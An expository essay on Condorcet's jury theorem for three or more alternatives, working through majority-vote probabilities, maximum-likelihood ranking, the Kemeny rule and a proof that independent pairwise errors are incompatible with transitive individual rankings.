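# Condorcet's jury theorem with three or more alternatives: independent pairwise judgements and transitive rankings

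## The jury theorem for two options and the difficulty with three

Condorcet's jury theorem is about majority votes on questions that have a right answer. Suppose that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and that the voters make their mistakes independently. Then a majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and the chance of a wrong majority shrinks towards zero as the group grows. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, published the argument in 1785, but scholars then forgot it for more than a century. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) credits its rediscovery to Duncan Black, a Scottish economist whose book on committees and elections appeared in 1958.

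A jury has two options, but an electorate or a hiring committee often has more. For three or more alternatives, Condorcet broke the question into pairs and had the voters judge each pair. The economist Peyton Young later followed this approach, as List and Goodin (2001) point out in *Epistemic Democracy*. The usual statement of this extension assumes that a voter's mistake on one pair is independent of the same voter's mistakes on other pairs, and that each voter's judgements form a consistent ranking. These two assumptions contradict each other, so at least one must be given up.

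### The theorem for two options

Take two alternatives, a and b, and a group that chooses between them by majority vote. The theorem has three premises.

*A correct answer exists.* One of the two alternatives is better, regardless of how the vote goes. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann call this the main metaphysical assumption of the subject. It is easy to accept when the question is whether a defendant committed a crime, but much harder when the question is who should be president. Black rejected the idea of an independent standard of correctness in elections. Mathematics cannot settle that dispute, so what follows assumes that a correct answer exists.

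The theorem assumes that every voter has the same accuracy p, and that p is above 1/2. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi, 2021) defines accuracy as a conditional probability, the probability that a voter places a over b given that a is in fact better. Someone reading the ballots wants the reverse, the probability that a is better given the votes, and finding it takes a further step.

*The voters are independent of one another.* Two events are independent when learning that one has happened doesn't change the probability of the other. The probability of both is then the product of their separate probabilities. The premise is that, given which alternative is better, one voter's error carries no information about another's. The condition is needed because votes are evidence about which alternative is better. If ten competent voters have chosen a, an outsider who doesn't know the truth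 should expect the eleventh to choose a as well. Once the outsider knows the truth, the ten votes give no further information about the eleventh. Voters who share evidence can violate this premise even if they never speak to each other.

Given these premises, and an odd number of voters so that no tie can occur, Condorcet's theorem has two conclusions:

- the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows;
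- that probability tends to 1 as the number of voters tends to infinity.

For n voters one can compute the probability exactly, by adding up the probabilities of all the outcomes in which more than half are right:

P(n) = Σ C(n, h) · p^h · (1 − p)^(n − h), with h running from (n + 1)/2 to n.

C(n, h) is the number of ways to choose h of the n voters, and the rest of each term is the probability that those h voters are right and the others are wrong.

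Suppose each voter is right with probability p = 0.6. Siscoe (2022), in *Marquis de Condorcet’s Jury Theorem and Democracy*, works out the probability that the majority is right when there are three voters. All three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. Exactly one is wrong in three possible cases, each with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144. The total is 0.216 + 3 × 0.144 = 0.648. List and Goodin give 0.753 for 11 voters, 0.926 for 51 and 0.979 for 101. The probability rises much more slowly when p is close to 0.5. At p = 0.51, the majority is right with probability 0.580 for 101 voters and only 0.737 for 1,001.

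Why should two more voters always help? Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, give a short argument. Two newcomers can change the result only if the existing majority rests on a single vote. If that majority is wrong, two correct newcomers repair it. If it is right, two mistaken newcomers spoil it. Write the old group size as n = 2k + 1. The probability of a repair is then p · C(n, k) · (p(1 − p))^(k+1), and the probability of a spoiling is the same expression with 1 − p in place of the leading p. The difference between them is

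P(n + 2) − P(n) = (2p − 1) · C(n, k) · (p(1 − p))^(k+1),

which is positive whenever p lies above 1/2 and below 1. Going from one voter to three at p = 0.6, the formula gives 0.2 × 1 × 0.24 = 0.048, exactly the step from 0.6 to 0.648.

The limit of 1 follows from the law of large numbers, by which the share of successes over many independent trials settles near the probability of success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) illustrates this with a coin biased towards the truth. Fewer than half of ten tosses may well come up "correct", but over ten thousand tosses with a bias of 0.6, the share of correct tosses will be very close to 60%. The majority is wrong only if that share falls below 50%, ten percentage points under the expected value, and a gap that large becomes rarer as the number of tosses grows. Shteingart and colleagues also show that the probability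 of a wrong majority is less than 4p(1 − p) / (n(2p − 1)²), which is 24/n for p = 0.6. This bound is crude (for 101 voters it guarantees an error below 0.24, when the true figure is about 0.02), but it is enough to prove the limit because it goes to zero as n grows.

By the same reasoning, larger groups do worse when p is below 1/2, and a very large one is almost certain to be wrong. When p = 1/2, a group of any size does no better than a coin toss.

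### From the votes back to the truth

The theorem gives the probability that a vote will pick the correct option. After the vote, an observer knows the ballots and must infer the truth from them. The standard tool is maximum likelihood, which chooses the hypothesis under which the observed votes would have been most probable. It requires a noise model, a rule that gives the probability of each possible vote for each possible truth. *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer 2012) treats each vote as a noisy perception of a correct outcome.

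Grossi gives an example with three voters, each correct with probability p = 2/3. Two voters place a over b and one places b over a. If a is better, the probability of these three votes is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/27. If b is better, it is 1/3 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/27. The votes are twice as probable if a is better, so maximum likelihood selects a. If both hypotheses were equally likely before the vote, the probability that a is better given the votes is 2/3.

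In general, each vote for a multiplies the ratio by p/(1 − p) and each vote for b divides it by the same amount. With two options, the majority choice is therefore always the maximum likelihood choice, and the ratio depends only on the margin. At p = 0.6, a 51–50 result among 101 voters favours the winner by 1.5 to 1, the same as a single vote would. A 61–40 result favours the winner by about 5,000 to 1.

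With two options, the case for majority rule is very strong. The majority's choice is the one the ballots best support, and it becomes reliable as the number of voters grows. The question is how much of this still holds with three or more alternatives.

### Comparisons, rankings and tournaments

A pairwise comparison is a judgement about which of two alternatives is better. A ranking orders all the alternatives from best to worst, without ties. Three alternatives a, b and c form three pairs, and a ranking determines the pairwise comparison for each.

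Not every set of pairwise comparisons corresponds to a ranking. A set of comparisons is transitive if, whenever it places x over y and y over z, it also places x over z. Comparisons that cover every pair form a ranking if they are transitive. Otherwise they contain a cycle, such as a over b, b over c and c over a, and no ranking matches them. A set with one comparison for each pair, transitive or not, is called a tournament, by analogy with a competition in which every player meets every other once and no game ends in a draw.

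Three pairs with two possible answers each make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 tournaments:

| Better of a and b | Better of b and c | Better of a and c | What the comparisons form |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | a | ranking a, b, c |
| a | b | c | **cycle**: a over b, b over c, c over a |
| a | c | a | ranking a, c, b |
| a | c | c | ranking c, a, b |
| b | b | a | ranking b, a, c |
| b | b | c | ranking b, c, a |
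| b | c | a | **cycle**: b over a, a over c, c over b |
| b | c | c | ranking c, b, a |

Six of the eight tournaments are rankings and two are cycles. In *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation*, Mossel (2020) represents each tournament by three signs, which record whether it places a over b, b over c, and c over a, with plus for yes and minus for no. The cycles are the two tournaments whose three signs agree.

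For m alternatives there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, and so 2^(m(m−1)/2) tournaments. There are m! rankings, since any of the m alternatives can come first, any of the remaining m − 1 second, and so on. The number of tournaments grows much faster than the number of rankings. Four alternatives have 64 tournaments and 24 rankings, and five have 1,024 and 120. Ten alternatives have about 35 trillion tournaments but only 3.6 million rankings, so a tournament chosen at random has about a one in ten million chance of being a ranking.

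### Condorcet's paradox

The obvious way to carry majority rule over to several alternatives is to take a majority vote on each pair. The majority relation is the set of comparisons that results. With an odd number of voters who all answer every question it contains one comparison per pair, so it is a tournament. It need not be a ranking, as Condorcet showed in the same work of 1785. Three voters are enough:

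| | Ranking | a or b | b or c | a or c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | a, b, c | a | b | a |
| Voter 2 | c, a, b | a | c | c |
| Voter 3 | b, c, a | b | b | c |
| Majority | none | a | b | c |

Each voter's ranking is consistent, but a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each by two votes to one. The majority relation is a cycle. Each alternative loses to another, so there is no Condorcet winner, an alternative that beats every other in a pairwise majority vote.

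Large groups can produce majority cycles too. Mossel computes that if each voter picks one of the six rankings at random, all equally likely, the probability of a majority cycle among three alternatives tends to about 8.8% as the number of voters grows. With three voters it is lower, at 5.6% (12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings). Neither figure carries over to a jury of competent voters, whose votes cluster around the truth. But pairwise majority voting does not itself rule out cycles. Grossi cites McGarvey's 1953 theorem that any tournament, including one with cycles, is the majority relation of some group of voters with consistent rankings.

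### Cycles in the group and cycles in one voter

The contradiction in Condorcet's extension of the jury theorem concerns a different cycle from the one in his voting paradox. The two are easy to confuse because the paradox is so well known.

In the paradox, no voter's own judgements are circular, and the cycle appears only when the votes are counted. But a single voter's judgements can also form a cycle. A taster who compares wines a, b and c two at a time, on three different days and without looking back at earlier results, may well judge a better than b, b better than c, and c better than a. A single voter's set of comparisons that contains such a cycle is called a cyclic vote.

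The majority relation can be cyclic even when no individual vote is, as in the table above. It can also be a ranking when one of the votes is cyclic. Suppose one voter submits a over b, b over c and c over a, while two others submit the ranking a, b, c. The majority relation is then a, b, c. Requiring every ballot to be a ranking therefore rules out cyclic votes but does not prevent Condorcet's paradox.

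If the alternatives have a true ranking from best to worst, that ranking is transitive, so a cyclic majority or a cyclic vote must be wrong about at least one pair. A cyclic majority is unwelcome but consistent with the jury theorem, which never excluded wrong majorities. Cyclic votes by individuals are more awkward, because the natural extension of the theorem assumes that a voter judges each pair correctly with probability p, regardless of whether they are right about the other pairs, while its usual statement also excludes cyclic votes. Grossi lists both conditions among Condorcet's assumptions and notes that they are incompatible.

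## Condorcet's model of voters who compare alternatives in pairs

Grossi's list has five assumptions, numbered C0 to C4:

- C0: before anyone votes, all rankings are equally likely to be the true one.
- C1: on every pair, every voter picks the better alternative with the same probability p, which is above 1/2.
- C2: a voter's judgement on one pair is independent of the same voter's judgements on all other pairs.
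- C3: each voter's judgements are independent of every other voter's.
- C4: each voter's judgements form a ranking.

C2 and C3 are both conditional on the true ranking, as is the independence between voters in the theorem for two options. Someone who doesn't know the true ranking can therefore use a voter's answers on two pairs to help predict the third. But if the true ranking is a, b, c, the voter judges a against c correctly with probability p, whether or not the voter got the other two pairs right.

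C1 is also a stronger assumption than it looks, because it implies that a voter is as likely to confuse the best alternative with the worst as with the second best.

Together, C1 and C2 determine the probability of any single vote. If the true ranking is a, b, c and a voter submits b, c, a, the voter is right about b and c but wrong about the other two pairs. This vote has probability p(1 − p)², or 0.096 at p = 0.6. The correct vote has probability p³, or 0.216.

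Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, reconstructed Condorcet's reasoning from C1, C2 and C3, without C4. Grossi also drops C4, citing Young. Maximum likelihood does not require C0, which is needed only to state the probability that a given ranking is true.

### What Condorcet wrote in 1785

Condorcet's *Essai* contains no such list. Urken (2008), in *Grokking Condorcet's 1785 Essai*, ranks the book, which is almost 500 pages long, among the most cited and least read works in voting theory. The closest passage to a list is in the preface, which Barnett (2020) quotes in translation in *The French Connection*. In it, Condorcet supposes that the voters are equally right-minded and have equal insight, that none of them influences the others, and that all vote in good faith. He wrote v for the probability of a true decision and e for the probability of a false one, so v is p in the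 modern model and e is 1 − p.

C1 comes from the assumption that voters have equal insight, and the assumption that they do not influence one another is close to C3 but weaker. Nothing in the passage concerns how one voter's judgements on different pairs are related. C2 is needed only to multiply the probabilities of separate comparisons to get the probability of a whole ranking.

C4, however, does have a basis in the text. Condorcet wanted each voter to rank the candidates. He then split that ranking into "propositions" of the form "A is better than B", each with a "contradictory proposition", its negation. An "opinion" is a complete set of propositions. It is possible if it corresponds to an order of merit and "impossible" if it contains a contradiction.

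His first example has 60 voters:

| Ranking | Voters |
|---|---|
| a, c, b | 23 |
| b, c, a | 19 |
| c, b, a | 16 |
| c, a, b | 2 |

If each voter named only a favourite, a would win with 23 votes and c would come last with 18. On the pairwise propositions, however, the voters place c over a by 37 to 23, c over b by 41 to 19, and b over a by 35 to 25. The majority opinion is therefore the ranking c, b, a.

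Every voter in this procedure submits an order, so an impossible opinion can arise only from the count. In a passage quoted in the encyclopedia article *Condorcet paradox* (translated by Fiona Sommerlad and Iain McLean, 1989), Condorcet writes that a self-contradictory vote "would have to be discounted" and that the form of voting should make such votes impossible. Young's version of the model therefore differs from Condorcet's in allowing voters to submit cycles.

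It is also debatable how far Condorcet thought of an election as a search for the truth. In *Theories of the General Interest and the Logical Problem of Aggregation*, Guilbaud (1952) separated two problems in the *Essai*, finding the correct answer and finding out what the majority wants. He thought that Condorcet, when dealing with rankings, tended to give up on any standard of merit beyond the voters' own opinions. Young's reading assumes a true order of merit, and one of the passages that Guilbaud himself quotes supports Young. Condorcet argues there that the majority's opinion should decide because a proposition that 15 people declare true is more probable than its contradictory, which only 10 declare true.

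### An instruction for removing cycles

When the majority opinion is a possible one, Condorcet elects the candidate at the top of it. When it is impossible, the main text of the *Essai* has a one-sentence remedy. In Barnett's translation, one removes the propositions with "the least plurality" from the impossible opinion "successively", and adopts whatever opinion the remaining propositions form. ("Plurality" is Condorcet's word for a majority.)

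With three alternatives the instruction is clear enough. Young illustrates it with 13 voters, whose pairwise votes are as follows:

| Majority proposition | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 8 | 5 |
| b over c | 11 | 2 |
| c over a | 7 | 6 |

The three majorities form a cycle. The weakest is c over a, by 7 to 6. Removing it leaves a over b and b over c, which give the ranking a, b, c.

We can check whether this is just a convenient way out of a deadlock or picks the ranking that the votes best support, because the model gives the probability of the 13 voters' judgements under each possible true ranking.

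### The most likely ranking for the 13 voters

Thirteen voters have each judged three pairs, which makes 39 comparisons. Suppose that the true ranking is a, b, c. Then the 8 judgements that a is better than b are correct, and so are the 11 that b is better than c and the 6 that a is better than c. That makes 25 correct judgements and 14 errors. Each correct judgement has probability p and each error 1 − p, and the judgements are independent, so the probability of the whole table is

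p^8 (1 − p)^5 × p^11 (1 − p)^2 × p^6 (1 − p)^7 = p^25 (1 − p)^14.

(To be exact, this is the probability of one particular assignment of these judgements to the 13 voters. The number of assignments that produce the same table is the same for every hypothesis, so it doesn't affect the comparison.)

The same calculation for the other five rankings gives:

| True ranking | Votes that would be correct | Likelihood | Probability after the vote, if p = 0.6 |
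|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 8 + 11 + 6 = 25 | p^25 (1 − p)^14 | 55.0% |
| b, c, a | 11 + 7 + 5 = 23 | p^23 (1 − p)^16 | 24.5% |
| b, a, c | 5 + 6 + 11 = 22 | p^22 (1 − p)^17 | 16.3% |
| c, a, b | 7 + 8 + 2 = 17 | p^17 (1 − p)^22 | 2.1% |
| a, c, b | 6 + 2 + 8 = 16 | p^16 (1 − p)^23 | 1.4% |
| c, b, a | 2 + 5 + 7 = 14 | p^14 (1 − p)^25 | 0.6% |

The ranking a, b, c has the highest likelihood, so deleting the weakest majority found the ranking that the votes best support. The last column uses C0. If all six rankings are equally likely before the vote, the probability of each ranking after the vote is its likelihood divided by the sum of all six likelihoods.

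The runner-up, b, c, a, agrees with two fewer votes, which makes it less likely by a factor of (p/(1 − p))², or 2.25 at p = 0.6 and 81 at p = 0.9. How confident one should be in the winner therefore depends heavily on p. The probability of a, b, c after the vote is about 21% at p = 0.51 but almost 99% at p = 0.9. The six rankings come in the order shown in the table whenever p is above 1/2 (and below 1, since perfect voters would never disagree), because each additional agreeing vote then raises the likelihood.

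This is convenient because nobody running an election knows p, but it depends on C1. If some voters were more accurate than others, or some pairs were easier to judge, votes would have to be weighted according to their accuracy instead of counted equally.

The majority cycle fits the votes even better than the ranking a, b, c, because it agrees with 8 + 11 + 7 = 26 of the 39 judgements. Maximum likelihood would select the cycle if the truth could be circular. But the model assumes that there is a true ranking, so it compares rankings only with other rankings.

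### From the example to the Kemeny rule

The argument works for any number of alternatives. Let there be n voters and m alternatives, and write M = m(m − 1)/2 for the number of pairs. For any ranking r, let S(r) be its support, the number of pairwise votes that agree with it. The voters cast nM pairwise votes in all, so if r is the true ranking, S(r) of them are correct and nM − S(r) are wrong. The likelihood of r is

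L(r) = p^S(r) · (1 − p)^(nM − S(r)) = p^(nM) · φ^(nM − S(r)), where φ = (1 − p)/p.

The error ratio φ is the odds of a wrong comparison against a right one, or 2/3 when p = 0.6. Each vote that disagrees with r multiplies the likelihood of r by φ, which is below 1 whenever p is above 1/2. The factor p^(nM) is the same for all rankings, so the most likely ranking has the fewest disagreeing votes and therefore the greatest support.

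The rule that selects that ranking is the Kemeny rule, named after John Kemeny, who proposed it in 1959. Grossi states it in terms of swap distance, the number of pairs on which a vote and a ranking differ. The rule selects the ranking with the smallest total distance to all the votes. Since every pairwise vote either agrees or disagrees with a ranking, the rankings with the smallest total distance are also those with the greatest support. Monjardet (2008), in *"Mathématique Sociale" and Mathematics*, points out that there can be more than one such ranking.

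When the majority relation is itself a ranking, the rule selects it. On each pair, a ranking can agree with at most the votes on the larger side. The majority relation agrees with the larger side on every pair, so no ranking can have more support. With an odd number of voters, it is the only ranking with that much support, because any other ranking must agree with the smaller side on at least one pair. In Condorcet's example with 60 voters, the ranking c, b, a agrees with 41 + 35 + 37 = 113 of the 180 pairwise votes, and every other ranking agrees with fewer. With an even number of voters, some pairs may be tied. The order of a tied pair doesn't affect support, so several rankings can be equally likely.

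Pairwise majority voting therefore finds the most likely ranking whenever it produces a ranking. This is the model's closest counterpart to the result for two options, where the majority's choice is always the maximum likelihood choice. However, the alternative at the top of the most likely ranking is not necessarily the one most likely to be best, as Young shows in an example with 60 voters.

Finding the best-supported ranking can be hard. One could compute the support for every ranking and choose the one with the most, but Monjardet notes that 15 alternatives have about 1.3 trillion rankings. With three or four alternatives, the computation can be done by hand.

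### Why successive deletion fails with four alternatives

For three alternatives, Condorcet's instruction and the Kemeny rule agree. A majority cycle then consists of three propositions, and reversing any one of them produces a ranking. Reversing a proposition replaces the votes for it with the votes against it, so support falls by its margin, the difference between the two. Support therefore falls least when the reversed proposition is the one with the smallest margin, which is the proposition that Condorcet deletes.

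With four alternatives, the instruction can still work. Monjardet gives an example with seven voters in which the majorities place b over a, a over d, d over c, and c over b. The two weakest propositions, a over c and d over c, each win by 4 to 3. Deleting both leaves the ranking c, b, a, d, which is supported by 28 of the 42 pairwise votes, more than any other ranking.

But it isn't hard to construct a case where it goes wrong. Take 15 voters:

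- 6 rank a first and b second, with c and d below them;
- 5 rank b first and a last, with c and d in between;
- 4 rank c and d above a, and a above b.

Eight of the 15 place c over d and seven place d over c. The majorities are:

| Majority proposition | For | Against | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| b over c | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| b over d | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| a over b | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| c over a | 9 | 6 | 3 |
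| d over a | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| c over d | 8 | 7 | 1 |

These contain a cycle of a, b and c and another of a, b and d. Following the sentence literally, one first deletes c over d, which leaves both cycles in place, and then c over a and d over a, which removes them. The surviving propositions place a over b and b over both c and d. So a wins, but the ranking is incomplete because no remaining proposition determines the order of c and d.

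In his preface, Condorcet words the rule differently. One takes the propositions in order of their majorities, starting with the largest, and stops as soon as they yield a result. In this example the first three propositions are enough to elect a, so both versions give the same winner.

The ranking b, c, d, a has the support of 53 out of 90 pairwise votes, the most of all 24 rankings. The ranking a, b, c, d has 52, even with c and d put in their majority order, so b, c, d, a is more likely by a factor of p/(1 − p). It reverses only one proposition, a over b, which belongs to both cycles and has a margin of 5. The ranking a, b, c, d reverses c over a and d over a, which are each weaker than a over b but have a combined margin of 6. A procedure that removes the weakest propositions one by one can't take their combined margin into account.

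Young therefore departs from Condorcet's literal wording in two ways. He reverses propositions instead of deleting them, so every pair stays ordered and the result is a complete ranking. He also compares whole sets of propositions, reversing the set with the least combined support among those whose reversal produces a ranking. Support here has to mean the margin of votes. Two propositions that each won by 8 to 7 have a combined margin of 2, so they have less support than one that won by 10 to 5, even though the two received more votes in total. With support measured this way, the procedure is the Kemeny rule.

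It is unclear whether Condorcet meant this. His word "successively" suggests deleting one proposition at a time, which is hard to reconcile with it. He left no worked example to settle the matter, and Isaac Todhunter, the nineteenth-century historian of probability, found the obscurity of this part of the book unparalleled. Guilbaud had reached the same rule more than thirty years before Young, without using probabilities, by reading Condorcet as looking for the coherent opinion with the most votes behind it. Monjardet adds that, according to a study by Pierre Crépel, Condorcet's lesser-known writings on elections tend to confirm this reading. Young argues mainly from Condorcet's aim. If Condorcet wanted the most probable ranking, the Kemeny rule finds it and successive deletion sometimes doesn't. That is a good reason to prefer the Kemeny rule, but it is weaker evidence that Condorcet had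 it in mind.

### Where the calculation uses independence across pairs

The likelihood of a ranking is a product with one factor for each pairwise vote. Multiplying the factors across voters requires C3, and multiplying the factors for a single voter's three judgements requires C2. C4 makes the second step doubtful.

Young's example with 13 voters shows why. The table lists only totals, but if every voter submitted a ranking, we can recover the individual rankings from those totals. The propositions a over b, b over c, and c over a form a cycle, so a voter's ranking can agree with at most two of them. The table has 8 + 11 + 7 = 26 votes for these propositions, so each of the 13 voters must agree with exactly two. The only combination of rankings that fits is six votes for a, b, c, five for b, c, a, and two for c, a, b.

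If a, b, c is the true ranking, the calculation assigns the vote of each of the six who submitted it a probability of p × p × p, one factor for each pair. But a voter who has to submit a ranking, and who has already placed a over b and b over c, must also place a over c. The third factor treats that comparison as a separate judgement which the voter could have got wrong. Guilbaud had noticed in 1952 that the judgements in a single ballot are "interdependent", but he was explaining why majorities can form cycles and had set the theory of errors aside, so he did not ask how the dependence affects the probabilities.

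## Why independent comparisons cannot always form a ranking

If a voter must submit a ranking and has correctly placed a over b and b over c, the voter will place a over c with probability 1. If the comparisons were independent across pairs (C2), that probability would still be p. Truchon and Gordon (2007) use a similar case in *Statistical Comparison of Aggregation Rules for Votes* to explain why requiring transitive votes makes a voter's comparisons dependent.

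The two probabilities agree only if p = 1. Grossi's version of C1 allows that value, so C0 to C4 are compatible for voters who never make a mistake. For all other voters, C1, C2 and C4 cannot all hold. Grossi calls the incompatibility clear and gives no proof, but a proof is useful because it also shows how often votes are cyclic and how much independence a consistent voter can keep.

### How often one voter's comparisons form a cycle

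Keep C1 and C2, drop C4, and let a, b, c be the true ranking. The eight possible votes then have these probabilities:

| Vote | Wrong comparisons | Probability | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0 | p³ | 0.216 | 0.729 |
| a, c, b | 1 | p²(1 − p) | 0.144 | 0.081 |
| b, a, c | 1 | p²(1 − p) | 0.144 | 0.081 |
| **cycle**: a over b, b over c, c over a | 1 | p²(1 − p) | 0.144 | 0.081 |
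| b, c, a | 2 | p(1 − p)² | 0.096 | 0.009 |
| c, a, b | 2 | p(1 − p)² | 0.096 | 0.009 |
| **cycle**: b over a, a over c, c over b | 2 | p(1 − p)² | 0.096 | 0.009 |
| c, b, a | 3 | (1 − p)³ | 0.064 | 0.001 |

The two cycles together have probability

p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)² = p(1 − p),

which is 0.24 at p = 0.6 and 0.09 at p = 0.9. It is zero only for voters who are always right or always wrong. This proves the contradiction, since C4 gives cyclic votes a probability of zero.

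Cyclic votes are common in this model. The cycle a over b, b over c, c over a contains one error, so it is as likely as the rankings a, c, b and b, a, c, and more likely than the other three incorrect rankings. In a group of 13 voters with p = 0.6, about three will submit a cycle on average, and the probability that all 13 submit rankings is 0.76^13, or 2.8%. Yet Drissi-Bakhkhat and Truchon point out in *Maximum likelihood approach to vote aggregation with variable probabilities* that the literature on Condorcet's pairwise method doesn't always mention the problem.

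The table also shows the flaw in applying Young's calculation to voters who must submit rankings. At p = 0.6, the calculation gives the six rankings probabilities that add up to 0.76. They should add up to 1 when voters can only submit rankings.

Cycles can occur even when the accuracies are consistent with one another. Under moderate stochastic transitivity, a condition described in the review *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), whenever i beats j and j beats k with probabilities of at least 1/2, i beats k with a probability at least as high as the smaller of the two. Condorcet's model satisfies this condition because all three probabilities equal p. Its probabilities favour the true ranking on every pair, but a quarter of the votes can still be cyclic.

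Cycles can occur even if the voter has a consistent ranking in mind at every moment. Rubinstein and Segal (2012), in *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons*, study a person who picks a ranking at random, uses it to compare one pair, and then picks again for the next pair. Suppose the person picks a > b > c, b > c > a, or c > a > b, each with probability 1/3. Two of these three rankings place a over b, two place b over c, and two place c over a. The three comparisons are independent because each uses a fresh ranking, so the probability of a cycle is (2/3)³ + (1/3)³ = 1/3. Rubinstein and Segal prove that no other probabilities for the six possible rankings make a cycle more likely.

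With three alternatives, people who compare pairs at random in this way will be consistent at least two thirds of the time, so seeing few cycles doesn't show that someone has a stable ranking. For a jury with three options, one could similarly argue that the contradiction affects a minority of votes and that independence is a tolerable approximation. This argument gets much weaker as the number of alternatives grows.

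### More than three alternatives

With m alternatives, there are M = m(m − 1)/2 pairs, and a ranking with d wrong comparisons has probability p^M · φ^d, where φ is the error ratio (1 − p)/p. The probability that independent comparisons form some ranking is the sum of these probabilities over all m! rankings. Marden (2017), in *Notes on Statistical Models for Ranking Data*, gives a more general form of this sum, with a separate probability for each pair, and writes out the six terms for three alternatives.

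When all pairs have the same accuracy, the sum becomes a product. To see why, build a ranking by inserting the alternatives one at a time, starting with the truly best and ending with the truly worst. When the j-th alternative goes in, j − 1 better ones are already there, and it has j possible places. At the bottom it causes no errors. One place higher it causes one error, because it now stands above one alternative that is better than it, and so on up to the top, where it causes j − 1. These options are the same however the voter arranged the earlier alternatives. The j-th insertion therefore contributes the factor 1 + φ + … + φ^(j−1), and

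P(ranking) = p^M · ∏ (1 + φ + φ² + … + φ^(j−1)), with j running from 1 to m.

For three alternatives this equals 1 − p(1 − p), as it should. At p = 1/2, where φ = 1, it is the number of rankings divided by the number of tournaments. (The same product returns as a normalising constant in models that discard cyclic votes.)

| Alternatives | p = 0.6 | p = 0.75 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
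| 4 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 1 in 2.3 million | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 40 |

With ten alternatives and independent errors, even a voter who is right about nine pairs in ten would produce a consistent ranking only about once in 40 attempts. If every member of a hiring committee submits a ranking of ten candidates, it is therefore very unlikely that they reached those rankings by judging each pair independently.

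For any p strictly between 0 and 1, the probability that the comparisons form a ranking tends to zero as the number of alternatives grows. If the alternatives are divided into groups of three, each group forms a cycle with probability p(1 − p). The groups have no pairs in common, so under C2 they are independent. With k groups, the probability that none forms a cycle is (1 − p(1 − p))^k, which tends to zero as k grows. Rubinstein and Segal reach the same conclusion for comparisons that are coin tosses. They cite a 1962 theorem by Moon and Moser, which implies that, with many alternatives, the comparisons almost always contain a cycle through all of them.

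### Independence between each two comparisons is already too much

All these calculations multiply three or more probabilities, which requires the comparisons to be jointly independent. One could try to save Condorcet's model by assuming only that any two of a voter's comparisons are independent of each other.

Three facts can be independent two at a time without all three being independent together. When two fair coins are tossed, consider how the first lands, how the second lands, and whether they match. Knowing one of these facts doesn't help predict either of the others, but any two of them determine the third. Perhaps a voter's three comparisons could be related in a similar way, with any two independent and the third never completing a cycle.

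They can't. Define three variables for one voter:

- X is 1 if the voter places a over b, and 0 otherwise;
- Y is 1 if the voter places b over c, and 0 otherwise;
- Z is 1 if the voter places a over c, and 0 otherwise.

Let q, s and t be the probabilities that X, Y and Z equal 1. If Z equals X or Y, one factor of the product (X − Z)(Y − Z) is 0, so the product is 0. Otherwise X and Y are equal and Z differs from both, so the product is 1. The vote is then a cycle, with a over b, b over c and c over a if X and Y are 1, and the reverse if they are 0. The product is therefore 1 for every cyclic vote and 0 for every ranking, so its expected value is the probability of a cyclic vote.

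Multiplying out gives XY − XZ − YZ + Z², and Z² is the same as Z because Z is 0 or 1. No term contains all three variables. To find the expected value we only need the expected products of two variables at a time, and for two independent variables these are the products of their probabilities. So

P(cycle) = qs − qt − st + t = qs(1 − t) + (1 − q)(1 − s)t.

Rubinstein and Segal use the expression on the right for three fully independent comparisons. The probability of a cycle is therefore the same whether the comparisons are jointly independent or only independent two at a time. With equal accuracies, it is p(1 − p).

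Suppose a voter tosses one coin to decide between a and b and another to decide between b and c, then places a over c exactly when the answers to "is a over b?" and "is b over c?" match. The four possible votes, each with probability 1/4, are the rankings a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b, and the cycle b over a, a over c, c over b. Three fully independent tosses would also give a cycle with probability 1/4, but that probability would be split equally between two possible cycles, whereas here only one of them can occur.

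Mossel gives an equivalent formula using his three signs x, y and z, each plus or minus one, for a over b, b over c and c over a. The expression (1 + xy + xz + yz)/4 is 1 for a cycle and 0 for a ranking. He uses it for majority votes, but it also applies to a single voter, and it too combines the answers only in pairs.

### What a consistent voter can still be unsure about

A voter who always submits a ranking has P(cycle) = 0. Neither term in the formula can be negative, so both must be zero. The term qs(1 − t) is zero only if q = 0, s = 0 or t = 1. The term (1 − q)(1 − s)t is zero only if q = 1, s = 1 or t = 0. Choosing one condition for each term, and leaving out the combinations that contradict themselves, leaves six cases:

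| Certain comparisons | Position that never changes | Pair that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| a over b, a over c | a first | b and c |
| b over a, b over c | b first | a and c |
| c over a, c over b | c first | a and b |
| b over a, c over a | a last | b and c |
| a over b, c over b | b last | a and c |
| a over c, b over c | c last | a and b |

At least two of the three comparisons are certain in every case. The voter always puts one particular alternative first, or always puts it last, and can vary only the order of the other two. In Condorcet's model each comparison is right with probability p, so none is certain if p lies between 1/2 and 1. C1 and C4 therefore contradict even the weaker form of C2.

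Giving the pairs different accuracies doesn't remove the contradiction. If the true ranking is a, b, c and every comparison is more likely to be right than wrong, only the first and last rows of the table remain. The voter may confuse b with c or a with b, but not both, and can never confuse a with c.

The result extends to any number of alternatives. A pair is open if the voter's comparison of it is uncertain. Any three alternatives contain at most one open pair, so a–b and a–c cannot both be open. This means no alternative can belong to two open pairs. Every other alternative must also rank above both members of an open pair or below both.

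A voter who satisfies both conditions therefore has a fixed order in mind and can depart from it only by swapping certain neighbouring alternatives. No alternative can be involved in more than one possible swap, and the swaps must be independent (jointly under C2 as stated, or two at a time under the weaker condition). If every comparison is more likely right than wrong, the fixed order is the true ranking.

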